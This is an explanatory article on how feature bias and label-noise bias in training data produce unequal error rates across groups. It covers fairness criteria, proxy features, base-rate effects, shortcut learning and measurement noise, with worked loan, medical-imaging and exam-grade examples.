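# Feature Bias and Label-Noise Bias: How Flaws in Training Data Produce Unequal Error Rates

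## Features, labels and the two ways training data can be unfair

Feature bias and label-noise bias are two flaws in training data that can make a machine-learning model err more often about one group of people than about another. In feature bias, the model's input about each person reveals the person's group or measures the groups differently, so error rates differ even if every answer in the training data is correct. In label-noise bias, some of those answers are wrong, and how often or in which direction they are wrong depends on the group. The resulting gaps can look much the same, but the remedies differ, and a remedy for one flaw can be useless against the other.

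### A loan model and its training data

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether loan applicants will repay, and it has a file on each of several thousand past applicants. The *features* are the entries that describe an applicant, such as income, time in the present job and postcode. The *true label* is whether the applicant really would repay, with repayment as the positive class. The file contains only a *recorded label*. For applicants who got a loan, the two labels will mostly agree. But the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it uses the loan officer's opinion at the time instead, the recorded label is one person's guess at the true label. Each applicant also has a *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that defines the groups being compared, here called A and B.

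Supervised learning turns these files into a model. An algorithm takes a formula that converts features into a score, compares the scores with the recorded labels, and adjusts the formula to minimise the average error over all the files. If the error is the squared difference between score and label, the best possible score is the share of positives among people with exactly those features, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. If 60 of 100 past applicants with a given profile have "repaid" on file, the next applicant with that profile scores 0.6. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. If a bad loan costs the bank as much as a wrongly refused one, the threshold that minimises cost is one half, and it is higher if bad loans cost more.

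This procedure does not use group membership, so a formula that fits group A well and group B badly can still have the lowest average error, particularly if A is large. It also uses only the recorded labels, not the true ones, so 60 "repaid" entries out of 100 give a score of 0.6 whether or not the entries are correct.

### Counting errors by group

Now suppose the bank somehow learns the true labels of 100 new applicants from each group and sets them against the model's decisions.

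| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Group B | 24 | 16 | 12 | 48 |

The *base rate*, the share of a group whose label is positive, is 60% in A and 40% in B. The *true positive rate*, the share of truly positive cases that the model classifies as positive, is 80% in A (48 of 60) and 60% in B (24 of 40). The *false positive rate*, the share of truly negative cases that the model classifies as positive, is 20% in both groups (8 of 40 in A and 12 of 60 in B). So the model approves the same share of defaulters in both groups, but it rejects 40% of B's good payers and only 20% of A's.

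Three fairness criteria recur in the literature. *Demographic parity* requires that the groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. The model fails it because it approves 56% of group A and 36% of group B. The other two criteria come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The model fails this one too, by 20 percentage points. *Equalized odds* is stricter and requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The model's false positive rates are equal, but it fails because its true positive rates differ.

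A model can satisfy some of these criteria and fail another. If the bank approved eight more of B's good payers, the true positive rate in B would rise to 80% and the model would satisfy both equal opportunity and equalized odds. It would still fail demographic parity, because it would approve 56% of A and 44% of B. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, which the table illustrates. First, the bank could satisfy it by approving 20 more applicants from B who will all default, which helps no good payer. Second, a model that made no mistakes would always satisfy equalized odds, but here it would violate demographic parity by approving 60% of A and 40% of B.

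But that argument depends on having the true label. Suppose loan officers had marked ten of B's 40 good payers as bad risks, and a model reproduced the officers' records exactly. Its true positive rate measured against those records would be 100% in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But it would identify only 30 of the 40 applicants in B who would actually repay, a true positive rate of 75%. Demographic parity does not use labels, which is a weakness when the labels are right but gives partial protection when they are wrong.

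Another measure, the *AUC* of a score, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Flawed inputs and flawed answers

Both flaws can arise in the loan example, and *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives a case of each. A lender might use the number of days worked in the past three years to measure how stable an applicant's employment is. Women who took maternity leave will have fewer days on file than equally stable colleagues. Because the feature mismeasures their stability, the model would underrate them even if every repayment record were accurate. Feature bias can also occur without measurement error, as when an accurate postcode serves as a *proxy feature*, one that partly predicts the sensitive attribute, and so lets the model treat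 two otherwise identical applicants differently.

Their example of a label flaw is a loan officer who discriminates directly. In the simplest version, the officer refuses 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay, and nobody else's label changes. The natural measure of this flaw is the *flip rate*, the share of people in a given group and true class whom the data record as the opposite class. Here it is 10% for people in the poor neighbourhood who could repay and zero for everyone else. Label errors that occur at the same rate in every class and group are label noise, but not label-noise bias.

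Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, analyse both flaws in one mathematical model. A firm accepts or rejects people from two groups based on a score, using past data to estimate how likely a person with a given score is to be qualified. In the labelling version, earlier decision makers recognised a qualified member of the disadvantaged group only with probability β, so the group's estimated chance of being qualified is β times the real one at every score. If β is 0.75, people whose real chance is 60% appear to have a chance of 45%, and a firm that requires a 50% chance rejects them instead of accepting them. In the measurement version, the labels are correct but the firm misjudges the features, for instance by systematically underestimating the group's scores, and so treats each score as weaker evidence of qualification than it is. In both versions, a firm under no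 fairness constraint raises the score it requires from the disadvantaged group and leaves the other group's threshold unchanged.

Real systems can have both flaws at once. A well-known example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that its inputs included prior arrests and the arrests of friends and family, which mismeasure criminal behaviour where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily. Rearrest, the outcome used to judge its predictions, can be distorted in the same way.

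### Too few examples of a group

People often blame unequal errors on a third cause, too little training data from one group. Suresh and Guttag use a story about two engineers to show why this is a separate problem. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability, trained on human ratings, and it rates women low. Collecting more women's files changes nothing, because the same raters scored the new files.

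There is a more exact version of the point in Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They split a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that comes from having drawn one training sample and not another. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that comes from using a model whose form doesn't fit the data. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available features. More examples reduce variance, and error typically falls along a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples and δ is the error that remains however large n gets. If the groups differ in noise, closing the gap without losing accuracy requires more features, not more examples. A noise gap is therefore a form of feature bias, since the available features are less predictive for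 one group than for the other. Noise in this sense doesn't include wrong labels, which Chen and colleagues left out of their analysis. When labels are wrong, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Underrepresentation may matter less in practice than its reputation suggests. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept them in the test data, then measured the gap in true positive rates for eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Removing 80% of the group changed the gap by at most 0.03. Removing the whole group had a larger effect in some cases. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, it increased the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21. But flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels, with every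 woman still in the data, also increased it to 0.21. On a set of chest X-rays, the same amount of flipping increased the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, while removing all the women increased it only to 0.06.

These results come mostly from simple models on tables of data, where a model may learn nearly everything it needs for the smaller group from the larger group's examples. They probably carry over less well to groups that look unlike anything in the training set. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 finding that an image classifier did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India, countries nearly absent from its training data. Ceccon and colleagues also warn that adding a group with carelessly labelled data can be worse than leaving it out. When a fifth of the positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave the smaller gap in six of the eight combinations,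 but the difference was larger than its own standard deviation in only one of those six, so the safer conclusion is that extra data with bad labels did not reliably help.

### A causal scheme

The definitions so far describe where a flaw appears in the data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025), which concerns medical imaging, starts instead from how the data were generated. A patient has an underlying condition Z, which nobody observes directly, and a sensitive attribute A. The image contains features caused by the condition, written X_Z, such as the visible signs of a tumour, and features caused by group membership, written X_A, such as skin pigmentation where the attribute is race. The recorded label Y reflects Z but may be faulty, so Z serves as the true label.

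The data are unbiased if, once X_Z is known, X_A adds nothing to the prediction of Y:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

This condition means that two patients with the same signs of disease have the same chance of a positive label, whatever else their images reveal about them. It is a property of the data, not of any model, so if it fails, even a model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce the bias. It fails whenever group membership affects how the disease looks, how common it is or how it is labelled.

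In a *presentation disparity*, the same condition looks different in different groups. For example, if clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound earlier than clinics in another, the scans show the disease at different stages. A model can use marks left by the local scanner to identify the region, and learn a different appearance of the disease for each one. It will then make mistakes if the referral policies change.

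A *prevalence disparity* is a difference in base rates between groups. If some racial groups have poorer access to dermatology clinics, the proportion of clinic patients who are ill may differ between groups. This differs from underrepresentation, since a group could be small in the data and still have the right proportion of sick patients. If a lesion's appearance is three times as common among the sick as among the healthy, a patient with that lesion has a 67% chance of disease in a group where 40% of the patients on file are sick, but a 43% chance in a group where 20% are. A model that can infer a patient's group from skin tone will flag the first patient and clear the second, though their lesions look the same.

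An *annotation disparity* arises when the labelling process treats groups differently. Jones and Glocker imagine a language model that assigns disease labels to images from radiologists' reports, but less accurately when the reports are in certain languages. The labels are then worse for one group, even though the images and patients may be comparable.

Presentation and prevalence disparities can lead to feature bias even when every label is correct, because features may mean different things in different groups or reveal group membership. Annotation disparities correspond to label-noise bias. *Group separability*, the degree to which an image reveals group membership, varies widely and affects how much harm incorrect labels do.

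### Differences that are real

The criterion P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z) can fail for good reasons. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and fuller account of the scheme, pairs each harmful example with a legitimate one. Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people, so a model may reasonably infer age from a brain scan and adjust its prediction, as a competent doctor would. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs. Labelling differences can be legitimate too. Doctors may diagnose osteoporosis partly by the patient's age, so that two people with the same scan properly receive different labels. This is an annotation disparity without label-noise bias, provided one accepts the diagnostic rule.

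No statistical test on the data alone can distinguish the members of such a pair. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would persist in an unbiased setting where the model might be used, though they call this guide simplistic. It works well enough for Alzheimer's disease but less well for what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias, where the data accurately record an unequal world. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) says historical bias occurs when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic but in principle should not. Deciding whether the variable should depend on that characteristic requires a moral judgement that cannot be made by measurement.

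The loan table raises the same difficulty. Group B's base rate is 40% and group A's is 60%, and we assume these labels are true. Perhaps B's members earn less because employers discriminated against them for years. The difference in repayment would still be real, and a bank that used it would predict more accurately. But it is partly an ethical question whether the bank may give a lower score to an applicant from B whose own finances are sound.

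## How features that reveal group membership enter a model's decisions

A model can learn to treat groups differently even if every recorded label is correct. Deleting the sensitive attribute before training may not prevent this, because other features correlate with it and can still influence the result. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this policy, called *fairness through unawareness*, as counting a system as fair if it receives no demographic data.

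### Why deletion fails

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose twenty years of loan records don't mention skin colour. Its model learns that people from one postcode often default. If most residents of that postcode have the same racial origin, a bank that refuses applicants from there will mostly be refusing members of that group. Barocas and Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings" because other features still encode the missing attribute. They also point out that a proxy can be a sound predictor, so the bank can't delete every proxy without losing accuracy.

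A single feature may reveal a person's group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples. Several features can also reveal it together, even if none does alone. Suppose five features are each twice as common in group B as in group A, the groups are the same size, and the features are unrelated within each group. Someone known to have one of these features has a 67% probability of belonging to B. For someone with all five, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Deleting one feature reduces this only to 94%.

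Checking each feature's correlation with the attribute can miss a proxy too. Sharma imagines a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for a few people inside it. Its correlation with membership may be tiny, but anyone with a "yes" must be in the group, and a flexible model can treat those few people differently.

### What a model gains by inferring the group

A model that minimises average error will use whatever improves its predictions, and group membership improves them when base rates differ. Take two groups of equal size, with a base rate of 40% in A and 20% in B. The threshold is again one half, which gives the highest accuracy, as *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) notes. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives each person's chance of a positive label:

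odds of a positive label = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

Here π is the group's base rate, and the likelihood ratio is how many times as common the evidence is among positives as among negatives. To reach a probability of one half, or odds of 1, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least (1 − π)/π. This threshold is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in group A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 in group B. The lesion in the earlier example had a ratio of 3, so the model flagged the patient in group A and cleared the patient in group B.

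To see what this does to error rates, suppose the evidence comes in three strengths and means the same thing in both groups.

| Evidence | Share of positives who have it | Share of negatives who have it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a positive label in A | Chance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 10% | 5 | 77% | 56% |
| Moderate | 30% | 10% | 3 | 67% | 43% |
| Weak | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 14% | 6% |

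In group A, the model calls people with strong or moderate evidence positive, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%. In group B, it calls only people with strong evidence positive, so the rates are 50% and 10%. In general, requiring a higher likelihood ratio can only shrink the set of people the model calls positive, so the group with the lower base rate has a higher rate of missed positives and a lower rate of false alarms. The size of the gap depends on how many people have evidence between the two requirements.

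A model that couldn't infer the group would use the overall base rate of 30% and require a likelihood ratio of 2.33. It would then accept moderate evidence from everyone, giving both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, which satisfies equalized odds. But it would give everyone with moderate evidence a 56% chance of being positive, which is too low for A and too high for B. With 1,000 people in each group, it would make 400 mistakes. The model that infers the group makes 380, because it raises 80 fewer false alarms in B but misses 60 more positives there.

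An imperfect proxy for group membership has a smaller effect than a perfect one. Suppose 80% of A live in the north of the city and 80% of B in the south, and that location is otherwise unrelated to the label. The base rate is then 36% in the north and 24% in the south, and the required ratios are 1.78 and 3.17, so the model accepts moderate evidence only in the north. The true positive rate is 74% in A and 56% in B, a gap of 18 points instead of 30. The model treats members of A who live in the south the same as members of B who live there.

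For real data, Ceccon and colleagues measured group separability by training a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other features. The table lists their results, the base rates of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and the gap in true positive rates before they injected any bias.

| Dataset and attribute | Base rates | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap in true positive rates |
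|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, ethnicity | 73%, 18% | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Adult, marital status | 45%, 7% | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Adult, gender | 31%, 11% | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| German credit, age | 73%, 58% | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, race | 61%, 48% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 28%, 19% | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Employment survey, ethnicity | 57%, 50% | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 41%, 40% | 0.998 | 0.01 |

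The two datasets with the widest differences in base rate also have the widest gaps in true positive rate. The chest X-rays reveal gender almost perfectly, yet their gap is negligible, as one would expect where group membership does not help a model's predictions. For datasets in the middle of the table, the relationship between base rates and gaps is loose, so base rates are clearly not the whole explanation. It is also not known whether all the labels in these datasets are correct.

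### Is it unfair if the base rates are real?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that such a gap is usually not evidence of unfairness. In their view, a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose one threshold by weighing costs and benefits, and apply it to everyone, so that people with equal risk are treated equally. Error rates will still differ between groups whose risks differ, which is called *infra-marginality*. To equalise the error rates in the example above, the model would have to accept the people in B with moderate evidence, who number 140 per 1,000 and include 80 who are truly negative. If these are loan applicants, that means 80 more defaults, which can hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

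The objection concerns the other 60 applicants, who would repay and whose evidence is as good as that of applicants from A who get loans. The lender refuses them because other members of their group default more often, which they can't change. For anyone who accepts equal opportunity as a criterion, this is the wrong it is meant to prevent.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that ignoring group membership can itself cause harm. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral score overestimates women's risk and encourages harsher decisions about them. Wisconsin and some other places use gender-specific tools for this reason. The example refutes the case for a blanket ban on group information, but not the narrower view that group averages may be used to spare people a burden and should not be used to impose one. However, sparing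 and imposing burdens are hard to separate when judges compare defendants with one another.

They also give the best counterexample to their own position. A bank that wants to refuse minority applicants could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the bank's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that people with the same score default at similar rates regardless of group, and a single threshold treats them alike. Yet creditworthy people in poor neighbourhoods would still be refused loans. A single threshold is therefore defensible only if the bank has made a serious effort to use information about individuals. Better information would also separate people in the moderate category who will clearly repay from those who won't, and the group's base rate would matter less for both.

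US employment law makes a similar distinction. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a high-school diploma requirement for promotion because it kept out many Black employees and had little to do with performing the job. The disparity would have been legal if the work had required a diploma.

Part of the dispute may be about the threshold. If a missed case does a little over twice as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible in medicine, the best threshold falls to 30%. The required likelihood ratios become 0.64 and 1.71. Moderate evidence then meets the threshold in both groups and weak evidence meets it in neither, so the error rates are equal although the base rates haven't changed. If the evidence were distributed differently, the gap in error rates could shrink less or move to other patients.

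### When a feature predicts well in only one group

Groups can have the same base rate and very different error rates if a feature predicts the outcome differently in each. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. In group A, whether an applicant has a steady salary predicts repayment correctly 90% of the time. In group B, where many people work for themselves, it is correct only 50% of the time. Whether an applicant pays rent regularly predicts repayment correctly 90% of the time in group B and 50% of the time in group A. Group A makes up 80% of the data, and the model has no way to infer which group an applicant belongs to.

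Salary and rent history support opposite predictions for many applicants. Among those with a steady salary but irregular rent payments, 74% repay, because most of them come from A. The pooled model therefore always predicts according to salary. It is correct for 90% of A and 50% of B. In B, it rejects half of those who would repay and approves half of those who would default. A separate rule for each group would be 90% accurate for both.

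More data with the same mix of groups doesn't help here. Adding members of B doesn't help either until they outnumber A, and then the model switches to rent payments and its predictions become no better than a coin toss for A instead of B. If a postcode revealed the group, the model could learn which feature to use for each group, so deleting this proxy would harm the minority. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this as a problem of *subgroup validity*, a term from the economist Ian Ayres. If the labels are accurate, they recommend fitting group-specific models, which requires the group attribute that unawareness excludes.

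That remedy requires a feature that predicts well for B. If every available feature predicts poorly for B, perhaps because of measurement errors, a separate model for B will estimate its uncertainty accurately but may not make fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues described this noise gap.

### Shortcut learning

All the models so far were the best possible with the features they had, but training doesn't always find the best model. In *shortcut learning*, a neural network learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, and makes too little use of evidence that would have made it more accurate. When the cue is group membership, the errors fall on the people who don't fit the pattern.

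LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, work out how this happens in a small network. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two entries differ and negative if they match. Neither entry alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third entry is the cue, which agrees with the label except in a small share λ of the examples, which form the minority. The labels contain no errors.

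Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them step by step, each time reducing the error on a new batch of examples. At first, the network's responses to the cue and to the combination both grow geometrically. But the cue correlates directly with the label, so its response initially gets a larger adjustment, by a factor of roughly √d, or 100 if there are 10,000 entries. The cue soon determines nearly every prediction. Once the network classifies the majority correctly by a wide margin, those examples contribute almost nothing to further adjustment. This slows the growth of both responses, and the response to the combination remains the smaller of the two. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to have learned the combination if the cue had been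 absent.

The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a fixed share, simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron suggest that the network eventually learns the combination. The cue's influence stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches how often the cue is right. The minority's errors then keep strengthening the combination's influence, at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that contradict the cue. The rate is 0.40 when one example in ten contradicts the cue and 0.09 when one in a hundred does, so the network relies on the cue for longer when such examples are rarer. Even after the network learns the combination, some of its neurons still respond to the cue.

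A model may also rely on a cue because it is common. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. Such a network learns the features of large clusters faster and still gives them more weight after training. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are perpendicular and one unit from the origin, a cluster's weight is π/(π + v), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. If v is 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. If v is 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The common cue therefore dominates only when there is enough variance within clusters and the clusters differ in size.

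The severity of this problem in practice depends on the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers on small datasets in which a cue matched the label in 98% of cases. They measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of label and cue, and the last column below gives the lowest.

| Task | Cue | Validation accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
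|---|---|---|---|
| Is the square bright or dark? | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 1.8% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 7.3% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 99.0% | 9.2% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | 92.0% | 38.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so in the worst groups these networks were mostly following the cue to the wrong answer. Testing on the validation images did not reveal the problem because the same correlation held there. Three of the four networks classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions without learning from them.

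Gender did the least damage. Delzer and Bender attribute this to its complexity, since a network has to infer it from features such as beards, make-up and the shape of the chin. That fits the theory, and it is mildly reassuring about sensitive attributes that leave no simple mark on an image. But the experiments were deliberately harsh, with only eight training images in each minority group, and they don't show how common such failures are. In a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, the experimenters kept a natural correlation between a follicle's size and its stage of growth. Worst-group accuracy there was 48.1%, compared with a validation accuracy of 89.3%.

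### Does the model use the cue?

A network may encode a person's group, so that someone could recover it from the network's internal values, without using it to predict the label. The chest X-rays led to almost no gap in error rates, though researchers who knew only that gender was recoverable from them might have expected a large one. To test whether a model uses a group cue, researchers have to change something and see whether the predictions change.

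One approach is to vary how strongly the attribute correlates with the label in the training data. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, did this for hair colour in photographs, fluid around the lungs in X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with gender or sex as the attribute. They ranked the regions of each image by importance to the audited model, then compared that ranking with those of a model trained to predict sex and a baseline model trained on data balanced by sex. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's in ways the baseline doesn't account for, the model is probably using sex as a shortcut. Their measures responded to the strength of the correlation in training, as they should.

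This evidence is correlational, because two models can use the same region for different reasons. Changing how strongly sex predicts the label also changes the base rates for men and women, and the derivation above shows that even an ideal predictor would then change its decisions. The experiment can therefore show that a model uses sex, but not that it uses it wrongly.

*Rebalancing* removes the correlation instead. Researchers retrain the model on equal numbers of every combination of label and group, so that the cue no longer predicts the label, and check whether the worst-off group does better. When Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8% on the follicles and from 9.2% to 23.0% on the cancer images, but fell from 38.2% to 35.8% for blond hair. An improvement is good evidence that the cue caused the errors, but a failure to improve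 means little, because outside the follicle data the balanced sets contained only 32 images. If the real base rates differ, a model trained on balanced data will also give inaccurate probabilities for the population it is used on.

Rebalancing also requires researchers to know which groups matter. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a limitation of a related method, which minimises the error of the worst-off group on a list. In any population, there is at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two results. Either ordinary training would have done just as well for the listed groups, or the method can produce a model that treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training would. Success with the listed groups therefore doesn't guarantee success with the others, though they don't claim that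 every omitted group suffers.

Brown and colleagues introduced a third test, *shortcut testing*, in 2023. They trained networks to predict a disease and a sensitive attribute together, and varied how strongly the networks encoded the attribute. If the gap between groups grows and shrinks with the encoding, the attribute is probably driving it. According to a summary by Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, clinical models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. Shortcut testing more directly tests whether the attribute drives the gap than a check for encoding alone, but it requires retraining, so it examines similar models rather than the one already in use. The results are also hard to interpret for an attribute like age, which can affect the disease itself, because suppressing age may also suppress real signs of illness.

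Later work adjusts the trained model itself. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, found that a model's reliance on a cue varies from image to image, so an average over the dataset can hide it. They sorted images by where the shortcut seemed to lie, then altered the model's internal response to those regions without retraining it. Suppressing the shortcut regions and amplifying the relevant ones generally narrowed the differences between groups. This works best when the cue is confined to one area, such as the background behind a bird. Sex or race may leave traces all over a medical image, in which case any region they could suppress may also contain signs of the disease.

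## How noisy, skewed or missing features raise errors for one group

The features in the previous section's examples were accurate, but many real features contain measurement errors. Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that even when these errors have the same typical size for everybody, they generally hurt one group more than another if the groups differ in their averages or their spread. This holds even with unlimited data, correct labels and the same relationship between feature and label in both groups.

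### How noise flattens a regression line

Suppose a university wants to predict students' grades from an entrance exam. A student's grade y depends on ability z in the same way for everyone, y = α + βz. But the university has only the exam score x = z + u, where u is luck on the day, which averages zero and is unrelated to ability or group. Least-squares regression sets the slope to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Luck adds nothing to the covariance, because it is unrelated to grades, but it does add to the variance. The slope is therefore

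slope = β × Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

which is flatter than the true slope β. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. It is the right adjustment for prediction, since a very high score is probably partly luck. If λ is the noise's share of the variance in scores, Var(u) / (Var(z) + Var(u)), then the slope is (1 − λ)β.

The flattened line still passes through the overall average, so it is too low for students above that average and too high for those below it. On average, a student of ability z receives a prediction that is too low by λβ(z − overall mean). The group with the higher mean therefore gets the larger underestimate. Writing Δμ for the difference between the group means, and calling the true value minus the prediction the *residual*, Khani and Liang obtain

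gap in average residual = λβ × |Δμ|

gap in average squared error = λ²β² × |ΔV − (p₁ − p₀)(Δμ)²|

Here ΔV is the variance of ability in group 1 minus that in group 0, and p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population. Group size matters because the overall average is closer to the larger group's mean, which leaves the smaller group further from the point where the line is accurate.

In their worked example, the grade equals ability. Group A has mean ability 4 and variance 1, group B has mean ability 1 and variance 0.5, and B is twice as large as A. The noise has variance 1. The overall mean ability is 2, and the overall variance is 8/3, of which 2/3 comes from differences within groups and 2 from the difference between their means. So λ is 1 / (8/3 + 1) = 3/11, the slope is 8/11 and the intercept is 6/11. The average member of B has ability 1, and the model predicts 14/11, an overestimate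 of 3/11. The average member of A has ability 4, and the model predicts 38/11, an underestimate of 6/11. The two groups' average errors therefore differ by 9/11, or about 0.82.

The overestimate for B is an average that doesn't hold for its most able students. A student with ability 4 is underestimated by 6/11 in either group.

### What happens when the model knows the group

If the university adds group membership as a feature, the regression can fit a separate intercept for each group, and the average residual becomes zero in both. But ability varies less within groups than across the whole population, so noise makes up 3/5 of the relevant variance instead of 3/11. The slope falls to 2/5, and the line for A lies 1.8 above the line for B.

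| | Without group membership | With group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Average residual in B and A | −0.27 and 0.55 | 0 and 0 |
| Average squared error in B and A | 0.64 and 0.90 | 0.34 and 0.52 |
| Average prediction at ability 2.5, in B and A | 2.36 and 2.36 | 1.60 and 3.40 |

The second model is more accurate for both groups. But it treats equally able students very differently depending on their group, because it uses the group average to make up for weak evidence about the individual. Khani and Liang measure this by comparing a person with a counterfactual person of the same ability in the other group. They concede that critics dispute such comparisons. Race and sex come before almost everything else in a person's life, so it is unclear what it means to change them while holding ability fixed.

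The difference in treatment also continues after its cause is gone. Suppose B's mean rises to 4, so the groups have the same average ability. The model without group membership then has the same average residual in both groups without retraining. The model with group membership still marks B down by 1.8. If the university retrains it on the old data plus an equally large batch of new data, the penalty falls to 0.47, and after nine new batches it is 0.14. Once new data greatly outnumber old, the penalty shrinks in proportion to the old data's share of the training set, which is 1/(K + 1) after K new batches.

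Averaging two independent exams per student halves the noise variance and, in the model without group membership, cuts the original gap in average residual from 0.82 to 0.47. Adding more students from either group wouldn't reduce the noise in each student's score.

### Missing features

A missing feature is the limiting case of a noisy one. As the noise variance grows without bound, the feature's slope falls to zero and the feature stops affecting the prediction. If the exam were the only feature, the model would then predict the overall mean of 2 for every student, which is 1 too high for the average member of B and 2 too low for the average member of A. A model that also used group membership would predict 1 for everyone in B and 4 for everyone in A, regardless of ability.

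When several features determine an outcome and the data omit one, the harm depends on which group has the omitted feature. Suppose a bank wants to estimate income, which consists of salary plus informal earnings. Groups A and B have the same salaries, but only B has informal earnings, which average $200 a month. If the bank records only salaries and the groups are equally large, its model will, on average, overestimate A's monthly income by $100 and underestimate B's by $100.

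Khani and Liang tested both flaws on three datasets, which covered crime rates in 1,994 US communities, final grades of 20,798 law students and final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary-school pupils. They added equal noise to every feature or removed features one after another, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. For models without group membership, the gap in average residual grew wherever the groups' mean outcomes clearly differed. The means differed by 1.10 standard deviations between whiter and less white communities, 0.87 between white and non-white law students, and 0.26 between boys and girls at the Portuguese school. The gap didn't grow between male and female law students, whose means differed by only 0.005 standard deviations. The gap in squared error grew for the communities. It also grew between white and non-white law students, but only when the model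 had no access to race, as one would expect in a dataset that was 86% white.

The agreement is encouraging because these datasets violate the theory's assumptions. Their relationships aren't exactly linear, and their original features are already imperfect. But the experimenters added the noise themselves, so the tests show how a known amount of noise affects a model, not how much noise such records usually contain.

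### When one group's measurements are worse

Measurement can also differ between groups, most simply by a constant shift, like the underestimated scores in Liao and Naghizadeh's model. If the exam gives everyone in A one point too few, and the university fits the line to those scores without using group membership, the gap in average residual rises from 0.82 to 1.43. If the exam gives everyone in B one point too few instead, the gap falls to 0.45, because the shift offsets part of the overestimate that noise had given B. So a skewed measurement can hide the effect of a noisy one, and correcting only the skew may widen the gap.

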